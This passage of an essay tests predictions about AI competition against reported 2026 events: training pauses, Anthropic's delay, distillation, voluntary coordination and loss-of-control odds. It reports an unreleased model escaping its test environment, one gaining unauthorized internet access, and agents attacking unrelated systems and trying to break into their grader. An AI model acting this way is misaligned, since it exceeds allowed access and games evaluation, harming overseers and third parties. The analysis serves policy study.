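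*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay at OpenAI to September, after an internal model gained unauthorized access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security.

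We can use this record to test six predictions that people make when they treat competition as an agent with its own goals. Some of these predictions could hold even if competition is not an agent.

| Prediction | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Removing one actor changes little | Several similar rivals under the same pressure |
| Blocked pressure finds another route | People or AI systems that gain from a new route and search for it |
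| The process resists strategically | An agent that anticipates countermeasures |
| It has one consistent direction | A criterion of success that stays the same |
| It can be bargained with | An agent that can make and keep promises |
| Its victory is inevitable | Pressures that nobody can change or outlast |

### Removing one developer

Critch's agent-agnostic processes and Hendrycks's argument both imply that one careful company can't do much, because others will carry on. In the simplest case, in which rivals continue as before, a pause by the leading company affects the arrival of the next most advanced model as follows:

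delay = the shorter of the leader's pause and the leader's lead

If the leading company is ten weeks ahead and pauses for six, the next advance comes six weeks later. If it is two weeks ahead, the same pause delays the advance by two weeks, and a rival takes first place. A pause by a company in third place doesn't delay the advance. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the strongest hacking skills of any model. So when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, the public probably couldn't get equal skills elsewhere, and one company's decision made a difference for about two months.

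Rivals may not continue as before, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), claims that his company changes others for the better. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he writes, though he gives no figures. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the practices aren't good enough to justify this.

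Although they disagree, both think the industry would look different without Anthropic. The prediction that the industry would look much the same without a given company holds only if that company has close rivals and others don't copy its conduct.

### Finding another route

If a developer withholds a model or limits its use, people who want its abilities may try to get them in other ways. One way is distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says it had already found large-scale attempts to distil its models, and Fable 5's safeguards include a detector for them. A rival that succeeded could release a model with similar abilities but without the safeguards. The prediction holds up here, but people had to devise the new route, and they did it for their own benefit.

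Blocks can also hold for a while. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a single trick that would defeat its safeguards in general and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Anthropic's actions from April to June look like another case, since the company kept one model from the general public and then found a version of the same class that it could release. If the safeguards work, however, this change removed the reason for the restriction. Someone who looks only at whether the product reached the market will miss this difference.

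Competitive pressure is most likely to produce workarounds when a rule blocks one method but doesn't change the reward for success. A fixed waiting period for every developer would reduce the reward for rushing, since nobody would fall behind by waiting. Developers would still gain by secretly breaking the rule, so the rule would also need inspections.

### Strategic resistance

Hendrycks quotes the biologist Leslie Orgel's line that "evolution is cleverer than you are" to argue that AI systems will get around human controls. Selection finds solutions that surprise people, but it can't prepare for a rule that hasn't taken effect. If competition strategically resisted a slowdown, we should see opposing moves that no particular company, investor or AI system had reason to make.

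Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened on the day in 2026 that it announced its delay, less than two weeks after it joined the stock market. If the market were an agent that wanted faster AI, it would have tried to punish the company. One morning's prices are weak evidence of what investors think about safety, since investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise doesn't fit the view that the market acts to protect the pace of AI development.

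AI systems, unlike the competition that produces them, can resist strategically. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. These agents represented their situation and chose means to an end, and Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Hendrycks makes the same distinction when he says the problem becomes especially dangerous if AI systems intend to act selfishly. The prediction of strategic resistance therefore holds for some of the AI systems that competition produces, though not for competition itself, which is a reason to monitor those systems.

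### One direction

Competition steadily pushed prices down and ability up. Two months after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 was at least as good for most purposes and cost less than half as much. Customers can easily check both price and ability, and nearly all of them want cheaper, more capable models.

AI companies moved both toward and away from safety, and sometimes one company did both. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* notes that Anthropic released the model while it was preparing to sell shares and calling for a worldwide mechanism to slow AI development. The June release also fits poorly with Hendrycks's story about the law-abiding system and its rival. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and only the more constrained version was on sale to anybody who wanted it. The constraints helped it spread, because Anthropic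 would not have sold it widely without them.

Job candidates, customers and regulators can reward safety, as Amodei hopes, but only as far as they can observe it. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to help them get hired, which would mislead other companies about its importance. Competition may then favour companies that only look safe, much as Hendrycks fears it will favour AI systems that only seem useful. The prediction therefore holds for qualities that buyers want and can measure. Whether competition favours safety depends on who is checking and what they can see.

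### Bargaining

A cautious company cannot make a deal with competition as it might with an agent, because nobody can promise on behalf of all present and future rivals that they won't cut their own safety budgets. If the company releases products faster in the hope of keeping its safety budget intact, it has no guarantee that the pressure to cut that budget will stop.

The companies, however, can bargain with one another, and in 2026 they began to discuss doing so. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause alongside rival developers, though agreement might be difficult. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). On the day Anthropic announced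 its delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. It also praised competition for driving progress.

These are proposals and voluntary steps, and none of them lets one company penalize another for breaking a commitment. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, will try a wait of 14 days. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, and we should expect a company that slows down alone to choose a much shorter wait.

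Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees' so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. This addresses the problem of the two shirt-makers, who could each profit by secretly breaking their agreement. Bargaining can work if the parties can detect cheating and someone can punish it. The evaluators help with detection, but punishment would probably require a law.

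### Inevitable victory

Mowshowitz's earlier essay *Moloch Hasn't Won* replies to each of Alexander's fourteen examples. It points out that poison doesn't keep getting into the coffee, that most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on their armed forces, and that most people die of something other than cancer. Mowshowitz thinks pessimists reason as if every market were perfectly competitive, with many sellers of identical products, free entry and fully informed customers. In such a market, the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, which leaves sellers nothing to spare for other values, but real sellers usually have something to spare. The leading AI developers are few and their products differ, which may be why Anthropic could accept a delay.

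Some of the replies are weak. Farmers displaced most foragers, even though foragers never died out completely. But the general point is sound, because people often escape traps that look inescapable in a simple model. In the country where everyone must take electric shocks, a family could admit to each other that they all hate the rule, stop enforcing it at home, and then quietly tell their friends. Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish a cheat next time, and companies locked in a ruinous contest sometimes merge. People can also change the rules when they see a disaster coming.

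The best reply to this optimism is that the conditions behind past successes may not last. Mowshowitz concedes that everyday resistance won't be enough against an artificial general intelligence or another very strong optimization process. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest states and economies needed living workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI could do all this work, that limit would disappear.

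But losing one limit doesn't make defeat certain. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented coordination could stop natural selection among AI systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. Yet he describes humanity's dangerous passage to powerful AI as inevitable and, in his November essay, dismisses a halt to development as infeasible. That forecast could also be self-fulfilling, because whether a halt is feasible depends partly on what leading developers and governments are willing to do. Karpf thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes incentives, but he expects the worst outcomes if companies keep racing without it.

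Defeat is inevitable only if the danger persists. If the chance of an irreversible loss of human control stays at 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 13 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. If the risk starts at 2 percent a year but people halve it every ten years, the chance of never losing control is about 67 percent. The two cases are identical for the first ten years, so we can't tell from a decade without disaster which one we are in.
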